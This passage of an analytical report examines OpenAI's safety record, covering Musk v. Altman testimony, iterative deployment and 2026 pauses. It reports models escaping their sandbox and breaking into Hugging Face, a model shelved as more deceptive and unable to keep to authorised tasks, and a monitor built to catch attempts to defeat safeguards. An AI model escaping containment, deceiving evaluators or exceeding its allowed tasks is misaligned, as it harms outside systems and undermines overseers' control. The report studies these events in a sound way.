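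### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Several of the people involved testified in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission and enriching themselves. The witnesses spoke about safety, although Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

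Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021, as a witness. She said the company was at first "very research-focused" and people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but over time it became "more like a product-focused organization", TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI's work probably required significant funding. According to Piedmont Exedra, she also accepted that commercial AI products needed a great deal of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

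Campbell's concession about funding helps OpenAI. If building AGI safely takes very large sums and products bring them in, a turn towards products is not in itself neglect of safety. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman made this argument on the stand, saying that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Campbell described a change in what the company worked on, but she did not attribute it to a belief that alignment had become easy.

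Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, complained about management. In recorded testimony, she accused Altman of saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", "creating chaos" and undermining her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart. She reportedly helped decide on the Superalignment team's compute requests, so her reasons for leaving would be valuable evidence, but she does not seem to have given them publicly.

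OpenAI's side called Zico Kolter to testify. Kolter is a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety", he testified, and he said about 200 people worked on safety there, according to KTVU. He joined three months after the company dissolved the Superalignment team, so he could not speak from experience about how it had treated that team. The safeguards he described, such as training models to answer properly and monitoring their use after release, also mainly address current models.

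On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late under statutes of limitations of two to three years. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case failed on timing, the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had put products ahead of safety or, if it had, whether optimism was the reason.

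### Optimism as a contributing cause

In the strongest case for blaming optimism, commercial pressure would have supplied the motive for denying the safety team compute, and optimism would have made that choice easier to justify. An executive with too few chips and a product to launch would find it hard to refuse the team's request if he thought one mistake could be fatal and irreversible. If he thought the company would notice and fix faults once a product was in use, he could refuse and still consider himself responsible. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on testing in their reply fits this account. So does Altman's later remark, quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, though a person can dislike a field's style without thinking its problem easy.

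However, no public document or testimony shows an OpenAI leader refusing the team compute because alignment looked easy, even though a trial made private messages and Brockman's journal public. The former employees who explained their worries talked about products, racing and lost trust.

Safety investment might have eroded without optimism, since people who fear AI also hurry to build it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI arms race* points out that virtually all of OpenAI's founders have warned strenuously about the risks while trying to build AI as fast as possible. Musk told the court that the worst outcome was "that AI kills everyone", and conceded that his for-profit AI company, xAI, posed a safety risk too. KTVU reports that Joshua Achiam, who has a stake of more than $50 million in OpenAI, testified that in 2018 Musk had seemed to want to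 build AGI very fast because he was afraid of what someone else might do with it. Achiam told him in front of the staff that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. If Achiam's account is right, more pessimistic leaders at OpenAI might have given the Superalignment team no more compute than Altman's leadership did.

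## How did OpenAI answer, and does its later record bear the answer out?

OpenAI's leaders did not accept that they had neglected safety. They said they had a different view of how to achieve it, which they explained in some detail over the next two years. If they were right, dissolving the Superalignment team did less damage than the people who left believed.

### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman and Brockman answered Leike on X on 18 May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, helped pioneer tests for catastrophic risks, and kept improving GPT-4's safeguards after release as it learned from how people used the model. They conceded that the future would be harder than the past, and wrote that the company would need close feedback, rigorous testing, strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They added that nobody had a proven method for reaching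 AGI, so OpenAI would have to learn from evidence as it went. They did not address the compute that Leike's team had lacked.

"Harmony" here means making a model safer and more capable as part of the same work, and the technical case for it is good. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. The researchers who design the rewards can correct this during training. A separate safety team may notice the problem only when the model is nearly finished, when the team can do little except add filters or argue for a delay. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models, and works on rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour.

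But safety researchers are less free to object when they report to a manager who has to meet a launch date. Research on systems that nobody has built, like the Superalignment team's, also doesn't obviously belong in a team that is finishing a product.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Spreading safety staff across a company makes independent oversight more important. Ten days after Altman and Brockman's reply, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of its first members, which made it a poor check on him. In September 2024 the board turned it into an independent oversight committee, led by Zico Kolter and no longer including Altman. The board also gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

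Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each advanced model, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. The leaders Leike criticised therefore still make the first decision. No public report seems to describe the committee overruling them, which could mean that it has never needed to or that it defers to them. The committee's power to delay a release would not have got Leike's team any compute.

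### Iterative deployment

OpenAI gave a fuller defence in 2025, in a statement called *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*. Mowshowitz quotes the main passages in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* and disputes several of them.

OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. A developer who expects this can only practise for that moment, and will treat today's models with a caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had made this mistake with GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is smooth, developers can learn from each model how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI calls releasing successive models to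 learn from them iterative deployment, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company's policy is thus based on the belief that developers can fix faults as they appear.

Mowshowitz accepts the policy for current models, given proper precautions, but thinks OpenAI drew the wrong lesson from GPT-2. People were demanding that the company publish the full model, which it could not have taken back, and nobody yet knew whether malicious users would benefit. The fears look silly only in hindsight. He argues that the whole point of iterative deployment is to find out such things while you can still switch a model off.

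He also doubts that progress is smooth, and counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible jumps so far. He worries most about a jump at which safety methods stop working just as failures become far more dangerous. Lessons from earlier models would be least reliable at that point. He therefore supports iterative deployment only if a company also uses it "to figure out when to stop".

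A developer that counts only what it learns from a release will miss the release's other effects. Mowshowitz points out that ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Some of these effects leave everyone less time to prepare.

### Robinson's objection

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October 2026 he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays these passages.

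His example was a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not released the models for this purpose, so the harm came before the stage at which iterative deployment is supposed to yield lessons.

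Robinson also wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he criticised an optimism that assumes problems will get sorted out. The word "optimism" may be the newspaper's, but his criticism comes closer to blaming optimism than anything those who left in 2024 said in public.

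The safety staffer who quit wanted a change of culture more than a new rule. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought AI labs should run like nuclear plants, and that he made a similar comparison with airports. The comparison is imperfect, because nuclear operators and airlines also learned much of what they know from accidents. But they are now expected to show that a plant or an aircraft is safe before using it, and they do not rely on the public to find the faults.

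Robinson's argument could still hold even if OpenAI's safeguards improve. Suppose that each new generation of models is half as likely to cause a serious failure, but that such a failure would do four times as much harm. The expected harm then doubles with every generation. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but OpenAI would need to show that its safeguards are reducing the chance of failure faster than the potential harm is growing. It responded to Robinson only that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

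OpenAI had already moved some way towards his position. Five days before the essay appeared, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in those industries.

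### More reorganisations

After 2024, OpenAI kept closing and merging safety teams. Early in 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left in July. That month the company merged its safety organisation with research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. The Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, had earlier lost two leaders. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, and his successor later gave up the post.

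The merger could support either side, since a company would combine safety with research if it sincerely believed in "harmony of safety and capabilities" or if it wanted fewer people in a position to object. The turnover of safety teams is harder to defend, because the Superalignment team lasted ten months and Mission Alignment less than a year and a half, which is little time for work on problems that may take many years.

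The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 2 October 2026 that OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. These exits should therefore not count as resignations over safety.

### The August pause

OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are better evidence in its favour, because they delayed the company's own research. Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume.

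A second problem followed on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. Its *Path to Astra* explained that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

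On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

The company also described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which search the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest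 and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

### Why this is not the 20% pledged in 2023

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run a model and produce output) of the work it covers. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that the company says it will not bill customers for this. The estimate and the 20% pledge measure different things, though the percentages happen to match.

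The pledge was a budget for research, while the 2026 figure measures the compute used to monitor models, which rises and falls with the amount of work monitored. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 100 to run models under monitoring. The monitoring itself uses another 20 units, which is only 2% of the total. If the company monitored twice as much work, it would use 40 units for monitoring, but it might still do no more alignment research. Monitoring can catch a model that breaks out of its sandbox, but researchers still have to learn how to train models that don't try to break out.

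The distinction matters because, on Kwon's broad reading, OpenAI might count what it spends on monitoring towards the pledge. Altman has not clarified what counts as safety work. Tech Brew reports that he told the *New Yorker* OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### A shelved model and outside assessors

OpenAI halted more work the next month. From 20 September it stopped all training and evaluation of its top models after one of them escaped its sandbox and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge.

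OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to the 28 September Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In this case OpenAI did the opposite of what Saunders had described in 2024, when he testified that it repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

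However, OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales. Semafor argued after the August slowdown that "Safety is the product", because the company won't last long if its products are unreliable. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

The arrival of outside assessors that month may matter more in the long run. Outsiders had tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, but under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they worked mainly on models nearing release, and the company reviewed and approved what they published. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

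On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations that would have access to some of its internal resources. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and manipulation. METR, an evaluation group, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

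In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise on 12 September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. No outside assessor was in a comparable position to report on the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

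### Steady commitment or reaction to incidents?

The Astra slowdown is the best evidence of steady commitment. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of test results and a rule already in its Preparedness Framework, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, while the Superalignment team still existed. The current version requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model even if the company never plans to release it.

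The company also had commercial reasons not to slow down. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that some investors were disappointed with its growth compared with Anthropic's. It also relays the doubts of online commenters, who pointed out that outsiders can't check the safeguards and that a safety pause could hide a training run that was going badly. The outside assessors may eventually help address these doubts, but they arrived three months after the pause.

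Most of the other measures look like reactions. OpenAI named the Hugging Face breach as one of two developments behind the August changes, and it extended its monitoring only after models escaped. The wider halt in September followed another escape. Altman promised to embed evaluators after Anthropic made the same promise. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its safety practices meet new Californian and EU legal requirements.

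OpenAI reacts to incidents, as Robinson described. This isn't hypocritical, because the company openly believes in learning from them, but the approach is safe only to the extent that its worst failure is survivable. The 2026 measures mostly protect against models that OpenAI already has or is training, and they don't show how much compute it gives to the problem the Superalignment team worked on.

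On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published another joint statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This is closer to how Robinson wants labs to run than to what the two men wrote in 2024. But they have not said where the thresholds should lie. They also argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, so it is unclear how long OpenAI would hold back if the others refused.
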